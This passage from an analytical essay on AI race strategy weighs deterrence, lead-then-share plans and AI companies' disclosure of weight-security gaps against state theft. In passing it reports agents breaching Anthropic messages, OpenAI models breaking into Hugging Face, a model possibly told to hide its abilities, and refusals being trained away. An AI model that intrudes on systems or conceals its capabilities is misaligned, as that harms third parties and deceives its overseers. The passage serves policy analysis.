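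Federal policy makes such a balance harder to reach. In NSPM-11, the White House promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, an aim like that gives rivals a reason to attack. The promise may be only rhetoric, since American companies are about half a year ahead and the government has not built the merged national project that Aschenbrenner expects. But Chinese officials still have to decide whether to take it seriously.

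### Detection, red lines and escalation

Rivals can spot a large data centre from space but can't tell what it is computing. Important progress may come from an algorithmic insight a few sentences long, or from a model that a company uses only internally. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect spies to supply much of the missing information, and also propose inspections. Known breaches suggest that foreign agencies could learn a lot about American companies, since Cathedral's agents reached messages about Anthropic's advanced models within hours.

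The United States may find it harder to watch China's AI projects than China does to watch American ones. The security specialists whom Dean polled for *AI 2027* gave rough estimates that an American government project was more likely than a Chinese one to have a spy among its top researchers. The American government has ordered its intelligence agencies to give priority to foreign AI projects, in both the Action Plan and NSPM-11. Better information would help it judge its own lead, whether or not it adopted deterrence.

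Red lines are a harder problem. A nuclear missile launch clearly crosses one, but a company could move from ordinary commercial research to AI that improves itself without any single event marking the change. Even Anthropic has found it hard to tell how close its own models are to that point, and a foreign government with less information would find it harder. It might attack a harmless project or wait until an attack could no longer work.

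The authors propose that governments tell each other in advance which projects they would consider threatening and how they would respond. Vague limits can also deter, because a cautious government will stay well away from them, but they restrain only a government that thinks the threat is serious. A company two months ahead of its competitors also has reasons to keep going until somebody stops it.

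*Against racing to AGI* also objects that threats of sabotage could lead to military escalation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that the threat of nuclear war also discouraged escalation, and that a carefully maintained system could do the same for AI. Most of the attacks they propose are cyberattacks, which states already carry out without going to war. Their reply is reasonable as long as the cyberattacks work. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the American ones do little damage. If that happened, the United States would have to choose between accepting the rival project and bombing it. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States would probably have to protect its own data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation. Under that policy, bombing them, which is a last resort in the deterrence plan, could start a nuclear war.

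*Against racing to AGI* also argues that deterrence would probably slow AI progress without stopping it permanently. The delay could still be very valuable. If sabotage halved both countries' speed, a leader six months ahead would stay ahead by the same amount of progress, but each new model would take twice as long to arrive. Safety researchers would have more time, and getting it wouldn't depend on anyone keeping a lead. However, they could use that time only if the sabotage spared their own experiments, which run in the same data centres.

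## Plans to lead first and share afterwards

Under deterrence by sabotage, governments try to stop any country from getting far ahead. In a lead-then-share plan, a company or a group of countries gets ahead, uses part of its lead to work on safety, and then offers others something they want in return for restraint. The plan includes sharing because every lead runs out, and rivals will then have similar systems unless the leader has persuaded them to stop.

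Theft harms such a plan by shortening the time for safety work and by giving the rival part of what the leader meant to trade.

### Three versions of the trade

Holden Karnofsky described a version of this plan for companies in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, before he joined Anthropic. In it, a careful company gets several months ahead and puts its first roughly human-level models to work on alignment research. It also uses them to test how dangerous such models are, which could produce evidence strong enough to convince other developers. Careful developers and governments then join forces until together they can slow or stop careless developers.

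A leader in this position can publish safety techniques widely but would keep its model weights to itself. It has to choose carefully who sees demonstrations of a model's dangers, because a model that frightens one government may tempt another to build its own.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a version for countries, modelled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The United States and its allies would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep high-risk models away from countries that don't join. The benefits could include cheap access to models, computing capacity reserved for running them, or cash. Members that broke the rules would risk losing access to advanced chips.

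The most detailed of these plans is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative research note with a draft treaty. Nine founding countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would pay for a joint project to build human-level AI and then superintelligence. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would give the project a monopoly and let it pause for months at a time.

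A country outside the project could be "in good standing" if it stopped training frontier models and didn't attack members' computer systems. It would receive restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that the project wouldn't use AI to violate the country's sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought intends these benefits partly to discourage countries from stealing the weights.

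### How much security each version needs

Karnofsky asks for the least security, wanting theft to be at least difficult and unreliable for a state. He argues that imperfect security could still make each attempt take months. That might be enough for a company that needs only several months. He also expects a thief to need more than the weights, such as the software around the model and the working methods of the people who use it. This is reasonable for today's models, but a stolen model that can do AI research could help the thief rebuild much of what is missing.

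O'Keefe would have members impose security requirements to prevent the theft of frontier weights, but notes that sharing creates a related danger, because a country could join, receive weights or chips, and then leave with them. The benefits therefore have to attract members without helping those who later break the agreement, and O'Keefe thinks the scheme may depend on finding technical and political ways to do both.

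Forethought's draft treaty sets the strictest standard. It defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal, even with a state-level cyberattack. That is at least as demanding as RAND's SL5, while the leading American companies are at about SL3.

The project would also encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and give each founding country a part. Six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This is meant to stop the United States from seizing the project. It protects less against theft, because the whole model has to be available wherever it runs. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, so there would be more sites to guard. If all nine countries ran complete copies, and each had a 2 percent chance of theft in a given year, the chance that at least one copy was stolen that year would be about 17 percent. Forethought acknowledges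 that involving more countries could make security harder.

A merged project would also be a more attractive target. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that stealing from one project would probably be harder than stealing from several, but that China would probably try harder and perhaps sooner. The paper reaches no conclusion about which effect would be larger.

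### What theft does to the bargain

In the earlier example, one theft left the leader only three months ahead, no matter how long its lead had been. A government-backed project that had planned for Greenblatt's one to three years of safety work could therefore end up with only as much time as a company acting alone.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the loss of bargaining power. Suppose the leader offers a rival access to its model, extra chips and promises about the rival's security, which the rival values at 60, 30 and 10. In return, the rival must stop its frontier training and admit inspectors, a loss it puts at 50, so it gains 50 by signing. If it then steals the model, it no longer needs the access, and the offer is worth only 40 to it. Its own programme has also become more promising, so it might now put the loss from stopping at 70, in which case it would lose 30 by signing.

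A stolen model becomes outdated, so the leader can recover some of the value of offering access by building a better model and protecting it. But in a lead-then-share plan, the leader is supposed to slow down for safety work at about this time, so it may have nothing newer to offer.

Theft could also weaken the leader's position with other countries. The thief could offer them the stolen model, or cheap services based on it, without asking them to accept any safety rules. O'Keefe already expects China to compete with the coalition by offering technology on less demanding terms.

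An undetected theft is worse in one respect, because the thief can also sign the agreement and collect the benefits. Under Forethought's draft, a country that attacked a member's computers would lose its good standing only if someone discovered the attack. If a country valued the benefits twice as much as the stolen model, the threat of losing them would deter it only if the chance of detection was above 50 percent. The security specialists Dean polled estimated a 47 percent chance that the US government would learn of a theft within a month.

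*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in its role-playing games about AI competition. The thieves often acted secretly, and their victims learned late in the game that their earlier successes might have been "for naught". The games show that people playing a rival readily think of stealing, but they can't show how likely a real theft is to succeed.

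### Offers that keep their value

Chips hold their value best, because a country that has stolen a model has something better to run on them and so wants more of them than before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers four international schemes, some modelled on nuclear inspections and the nonproliferation treaty, and treats access to advanced chips as a key incentive for joining each one.

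The theft also makes it more dangerous to hand over chips. In the earlier example, doubling the rival's speed after a theft halved how long the leader could stop. The leader could instead offer computing time in data centres it controls, which it can cut off later, or chips with built-in limits on their use, which O'Keefe calls speculative. Either offer will be worth less if China succeeds in building its own chip industry.

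Safety methods also remain useful to a thief, but the leader can't get much in return for them. An unsafe copy of the model threatens the leader too, so the thief would know that the leader wants to share the methods even without an agreement.

Money and trade keep about the same value after a theft, though a country with its own powerful AI may need them less. A promise not to attack is worth less to a rival that can now defend itself better, but such a rival may also be less afraid that signing an agreement will leave it at the leader's mercy.

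Verified mutual restraint could become more attractive after a theft, since each side then has a dangerous model and reason to fear what the other will do with it. It also doesn't require either side to be ahead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* centers on this kind of restraint. Astral Codex Ten explains that an American president might propose it because the United States can't slow down alone without letting China gain an advantage. According to Lawfare, both countries would also be extremely open about their AI research, which would leave fewer secrets worth stealing.

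It is hard to check that the other side has stopped, since a stolen model is easy to hide. If the agreement failed, openness would also leave the leader without a secret advantage, because many developers would know what only the leader had known.

A commentary published by the legal research institute LawAI takes sharing further. It rejects racing as too dangerous and disarmament as too great a sacrifice. It argues that because one country's use of a model doesn't prevent another from using it, the United States could share each new leading model with China at almost no cost, and China would then have no reason to steal one. But this estimate includes only the cost of copying. A country that wants to use its lead for safety work or bargaining would also lose that lead by sharing, and this would be the greater loss.

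### Whether better security encourages racing

Strong security might make countries race harder, because the winner would keep its advantage and the loser couldn't catch up by stealing the model.

*Against racing to AGI* uses four payoffs to describe the race as its supporters see it, and notes that only the order of the payoffs matters. The last column of the table adds the assumption that whoever falls behind always steals the leading model, after which each side gets 2.5.

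| Country | Rival | Country's payoff without theft | Country's payoff if theft always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 4 | 2.5 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 2.5 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |

Without theft, the country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If theft always succeeds, the country does better by holding back. With these numbers, theft would have to succeed more than 80 percent of the time for holding back to be the better choice whether or not the rival races. A government would need great confidence in its spies to hold back on that basis.

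A second argument is that stealing a rival's model could reduce the pressure to race, because the thief would know what the model could do. Suppose two countries are level, but each sees a 30 percent chance that the other is far ahead. Each may speed up to be safe, notice the other doing the same, and speed up again. During the Cold War, knowing how many warheads the other side had could similarly reduce the pressure to build more.

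The comparison is flawed because a government can count its rival's warheads without acquiring them, but stealing a model to examine it also gives the government a model that may help it build the next one. The leader could instead let its rival question the model without handing over the weights, but the rival would then have to trust that this was the leader's best model and that nobody had told it to hide its abilities.

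Greenblatt replies that what matters is when a company will have extreme security, since he expects it to get there eventually. In his example, a company builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster. It does this mainly for commercial reasons, despite the risk of theft. Its security is weak, so China steals the model immediately. The US government then secures the company, so China can't steal the next model. But China's research is now much faster too, and the United States has to race towards far more capable AI to stay ahead. If the security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a stronger negotiating position.

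A leader whose model is stolen may have to advance a long way to regain its lead, even if it has more chips. Suppose the model speeds up the leader's research tenfold but China's only fivefold, because China has fewer chips. Each month, the leader makes ten months of ordinary progress and China makes five, so the leader gains five months. Starting level, the leader needs 2.4 months to get a year of ordinary progress ahead. In that time it makes two years of ordinary progress and passes through the stage of development at which it had meant to slow down.

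Uncertainty about the rival's speed makes this worse. In another example from the same debate, the leader could reach superintelligence in eight months at full speed. Its rival has stolen the leader's model but has a fifth of the chips, so it should need 40 months. But the leader can't rule out that the rival will get there in five, so it doesn't dare to slow down. Without the theft, the rival would first need at least 12 more months to build a comparable model. The leader could then count on 17 months, enough to finish its eight months of work while spending half of its computing power on safety.

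Forethought reaches a similar conclusion. Better security increases the lead that the United States can count on, because it has to allow less for theft. It can then go more slowly later, so security "probably reduces racing".

### What the disagreement depends on

Much depends on whether the fear of theft holds anyone back today. Greenblatt assumes it doesn't, and American companies do keep building more capable models with security at about SL3. Karnofsky went further in a 2025 interview with Wiblin, rejecting the idea that AI developers all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If he is right, changing the value of winning won't affect their speed much, and the case against security is weak. But Greenblatt's case also becomes weaker, because a leader that doesn't want to slow down won't use a longer lead for safety work.

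The timing of security also matters. Many sceptics think nobody can protect a widely used model from a state. If they are right, neither effect will occur. If companies can protect their models but leave it late, they might have to pause while they improve their defences, and that pause could be useful. Greenblatt doubts that they would pause, especially if AI is advancing quickly. He also thinks the pause would come too early, because a developer would rather stop once it has a model that can help with safety research.

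The two sides also disagree about how much chips matter. A thief with few chips poses little threat if computing power matters much more than the model, and theft might mainly reassure the thief about what the leader has. But if the model itself greatly speeds up research, theft gives a second country the means to race. The evidence from AI 2027 and Greenblatt's example is hypothetical, but the second possibility becomes more plausible as AI does more of the work of building AI.

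A believable promise to share could reduce racing without anyone giving up security. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) discusses a model in which companies choose how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. One variable, "enmity", measures how bad a company considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster that harms everyone. A company that expects a share of the winnings has less to fear from losing, and so less reason to cut safety. Theft also improves the loser's prospects, but it does so by giving the loser the AI model itself.

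The leader would have to keep this promise after it had won, when other countries might be unable to enforce it. To address this, Forethought proposes giving every founding country part of the encrypted weights and access to switches that can shut down the data centres. China wouldn't be a founding country, so it would have neither. It would have to rely on a promise from a project in which the United States held most of the votes, and stealing a copy of the model might look safer.

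## How openly the plans state the security gap

Plans that depend on a lead assume better security than the leading companies have. Anyone relying on such a plan needs to know how large the gap is.

Planners are open about the security gap to the extent that they name theft by a state as a threat, specify the protection the plan needs, describe the protection that exists now, and explain what happens to the plan if the gap stays open.

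| Plan | State theft as a threat | Protection needed | Protection now | If the gap stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Names China's Ministry of State Security | Isolated, guarded data centres and government help | "Barely able to defend against scriptkiddies", or amateur hackers | Hand the model to China, or pause and perhaps use up the lead |
| AI 2027 | China steals the leading model in February 2027 | SL5, which the leader reaches too late | Level 2 for weights and level 1 for secrets in December 2024 | The lead falls from six months to two or three |
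| Anthropic | In its safety policy, but hardly in its essays on the lead | Roughly SL4 for models that automate AI research | Sophisticated insiders and states using unknown flaws are "out of scope" | It may continue if competitors would, and the target lead stays the same |
| US government | In a 2026 order on theft by adversaries | The highest protection for its own data centres, no level for companies | No assessment | No answer |
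| Lead-then-share plans | In all three versions | From "difficult" for a state (Karnofsky) to impossible (Forethought) | Forethought's draft treaty covers only a future project | Forethought expects the leader to have less room to slow down |

*AI 2027* is a forecast, not a plan, but it answers all four questions, as does Aschenbrenner's essay. Neither was written by anyone with a model to protect or sell. Anthropic and the government could do something about the security gap, but they say much less about what happens if it stays open.

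### OpenAI's case for a lead

In July 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in the Washington Post that the United States and its allies had to make sure "democratic AI" prevailed over an authoritarian version. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI' will defeat* (Ma, 2024) reports that he warned continued American leadership was "far from guaranteed" and proposed four steps for an American-led coalition. The first was strong security to preserve the lead. The others were more data centres and power plants, rules on exports and foreign investment, and international bodies to set norms.

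Altman therefore put security ahead of chips, while Amodei's essay on the same subject three months later hardly mentioned theft. Altman had a recent reason to think about it, since the public had learned that month that a hacker had got into OpenAI's messaging systems in 2023. But the steps Ma describes don't specify a level of protection or estimate how close OpenAI was to having enough.

OpenAI still wants American leadership, though it now puts more weight on international rules. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for shared testing and incident reporting and has a section headed "The United States should lead". One of the company's main goals stated in the paper is to build an automated AI researcher, the kind of model whose theft Aschenbrenner fears most.

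In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *People must remain in control of the future* accepts that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, but argues that people must stay in control. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. It also argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

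Shared limits would make safety work less dependent on one company's lead, but theft could still undermine the limits. Suppose American companies stop at a limit for six months, and a Chinese developer that hasn't joined is six months behind and moving at the American companies' usual speed. It reaches the limit just as the pause ends. If it instead steals a model at the limit on the first day and needs a month to get it running, it could be five months past the limit when the pause ends.

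Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The two want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. A company could meet that condition and still have its model stolen, so it would also need to demonstrate security against theft.

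### What OpenAI promises about security

OpenAI's main safety policy is less specific than Altman's article suggests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the April 2025 version, explains that a model triggers security controls if it reaches "High" ability in biology and chemistry, in hacking, or in improving AI.

The controls in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* include strict access limits, several layers of defence, supplier checks, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. OpenAI intends them to work against "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from an amateur hacker to the Chinese government. The framework also cites general security standards such as ISO 27001. Certification under such a standard shows that a company manages security systematically, but not that it could stop a state from stealing its model.

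OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, is more concrete. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, and screens its staff. It also restricts outgoing connections by default where models run. Some of these measures resemble the ones RAND lists for SL3. But OpenAI again doesn't specify which attackers the measures should stop, so a reader can't tell whether the company has the security that Altman said the coalition needed.

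The policy is least detailed for the most dangerous models, which OpenAI calls "Critical". In 2025 OpenAI had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported early evidence that its Astra model might be Critical in hacking and promised to revise the framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later, apparently before finishing the revision.

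With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step, which would make it an obvious target for a state. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers two ways such a model could cause severe harm, through malicious users and through acting without permission, but it doesn't list theft of the weights. In jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. A thief could train those refusals away and run the model without OpenAI's monitoring.

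OpenAI strengthened its defences in ways that should also hinder thieves. Its *Safety overview* (2026) mentions "stricter isolation, checkpoint encryption" for Astra and similar models, where a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model. OpenAI also cut off its riskier research systems from the internet. It describes security mainly as limiting what AI systems can reach, but an intruder who wants to copy the weights needs a way out of the network just as an escaping model does. OpenAI may therefore be better protected against theft than its publications suggest.

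OpenAI also allows itself to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first establish that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and then announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's, and it must share evidence of this. That last condition is difficult to meet for security, because outsiders can hardly check a developer's security measures.

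### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) is much clearer about the protection models need, and recommends a security level based on RAND's scale for each dangerous ability.

| What a model can do | Recommended level | DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Substantially help people with limited resources to cause mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
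| Greatly assist high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | States might want it, but defenders can adapt |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour | SL2+ | The harm would be slower, and society can defend itself |
| Substantially speed up AI development | SL3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models |
| Automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | SL4 | A thief with enough chips could soon reach far greater abilities |

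SL2+ is DeepMind's own addition to RAND's scale. It combines SL2 with measures against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers.

Google DeepMind openly accepts some risk of state theft. It concedes that states might want a model that greatly helps with hacking, but thinks stronger security would probably sacrifice too much innovation. That judgement is defensible when applied to the harm from cyberattacks, since defenders can use AI too, but weaker when applied to protecting a lead, because a state could use the stolen model to break into AI companies and take the next one. Even SL4, the highest security level in its plan, isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations.

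The reasoning about weapons also has a gap. A terrorist group may be unable to steal a model, but a state could steal it and then sell it, publish it or store it carelessly. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on Zach Stein-Perlman's blog AI Lab Watch, criticises the companies for avoiding this possibility.

Google DeepMind expects its security recommendations to be effective only if the whole industry follows them, and emphasises this most strongly for SL4. It may still consider its own security adequate when it falls below the recommended level, for example because it matches what other companies do for similar models. If three companies with security at SL3 all build models that can automate AI research, and all follow this rule, each can justify staying at SL3 by pointing to the other two.

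The condition is sound because a thief who can't get one company's model may steal another's. If two companies with equally good models each face a 50 percent chance of theft in a year, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 75 percent. That chance falls to 55 percent if one company cuts its own risk to 10 percent, and to 19 percent if both do.

The outside review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new SL2+ standard but objects that DeepMind still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

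### What outside graders can tell

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve AI developers that have published a safety policy. The policies describe security so differently that outside reviewers have to work out what each company is claiming before they can judge the claim.

In a 2025 post, Stein-Perlman checked whether four companies claimed enough protection for their newest models and gave reasons to believe the claim. The companies had begun to treat these models as possibly useful for making biological weapons, and Stein-Perlman considered SL3 appropriate for them.

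| Company | Its claim in 2025 | Stein-Perlman's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies | Adequate if true, but doubtful because it excludes many insiders |
| OpenAI | Had "sufficiently minimized" the risks | Names no attackers, probably slightly above SL2 |
| Google DeepMind | Had reached SL2 | Credible, but too low |
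| xAI | Could keep its models from "a motivated non-state actor" | Very implausible, with no supporting evidence |

These judgements are more than a year old and rest on public documents, so they measure how convincing the companies' claims were more than how secure the companies were. xAI made its claim on the same day as a report that it had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations. Stein-Perlman also found nothing in xAI's plans about future security.

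Meta wasn't part of this comparison, but Stein-Perlman thought companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind were doing "basically nothing on safety". Since then, Meta has signed the July letter in favour of open-weight models and the White House accord, whose reported controls don't cover theft.

DeepMind made the most modest claim and got the most credit for honesty. Anthropic exposed itself to criticism by publishing the exclusion that made its claim doubtful, while OpenAI specified so little that a reviewer could only guess. Graders can mark companies down for vagueness, but a company that cares about its reputation may still conclude that publishing details is risky.

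### Reasons to say little

Describing defences in detail would help attackers, but this is a much weaker reason to withhold a general security level. A state capable of a serious operation will learn more by probing the company's systems than from a stated level, although a less capable attacker might be encouraged to learn that the company is only at SL2. Anthropic has admitted that some state attacks are beyond its present safeguards, and DeepMind has named a level, so both evidently thought that much was safe to disclose.

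Commercial harm is probably a stronger deterrent to disclosure. If two companies have equally weak security and only one admits it, customers and investors may wrongly conclude that the other is safer. The candid company alone is harmed by a disclosure that benefits everyone. Requiring every company to disclose the same facts would remove most of this disadvantage.

The remaining difficulty is that a company can't readily prove how secure it is, so its competitors may suspect it of cutting corners whatever it claims. This makes a promise to match each other's security fragile. But outsiders have good reason to believe a company that admits a state could steal its models, because companies have an incentive to exaggerate their security. Companies therefore don't have to wait for better audits before they disclose a gap.

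### Saying what they would do without the race

Stein-Perlman doesn't think a company should adopt SL5 alone, because less careful competitors would overtake it. He proposes that each company publish the security it would consider appropriate if nobody were racing and, when its actual security falls short, admit this and call loudly for all the leading developers to improve together.

Stein-Perlman expects that companies would say SL5 is needed for AI that makes their employees ten times faster. Such AI might only triple the pace of progress, since research also needs computing power. He thinks preparing for SL5 takes at least a couple of years. If a company waited for such AI before starting, it would see about six years' worth of progress at the old pace before it was ready.

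The proposal would be most useful if several companies named the same security level as appropriate. A government could then require that level of all of them, and none would fall behind an American competitor by complying. The companies would also find it harder to lobby against the requirement.

Anthropic and DeepMind recommend security levels for the whole industry, but neither recommends going as far as SL5 or regularly publishes how far its own security falls short on the same scale. OpenAI's policy requires a public statement if it lowers its safeguards in response to a competitor, but that wouldn't cover a company that had never built strong enough defences.

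The weakness of the proposal is that a company could call for SL5, blame its competitors for the lack of it and spend nothing. Outsiders could test its sincerity by checking whether it has begun the slow and expensive preparations, such as suitable buildings and new chip features. A company can begin these without slowing its current research much, so competition is a poor excuse for neglecting them.

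### Admitting the gap and changing the plan

Admitting a security gap doesn't by itself make a plan more realistic. In the earlier example, theft cut the time a leader could stop from 24 months to six. If the leader's managers admit that theft is likely but still schedule 24 months of safety work, they haven't adjusted the plan to account for it. To do that, they would have to do the most important work in the first six months or find a plan that doesn't need the other 18.

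Aschenbrenner made government security part of his strategy because of the security gap. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a strategy in which nobody has to keep a decisive lead. Anthropic admitted the gap and withdrew its commitment to close it, but kept its target of a 12-to-24-month lead. DeepMind published a standard but made its usefulness depend on others. OpenAI's response is harder to tell because it hasn't publicly specified how much protection it needs against states.

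OpenAI has changed its training schedule because of a security failure. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused some training for two weeks and delayed a large training run until 28 August. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research. But that failure was easy to notice because the models had attacked another company. If a state copied Astra's weights, OpenAI might never notice, so it would have no reason to pause.
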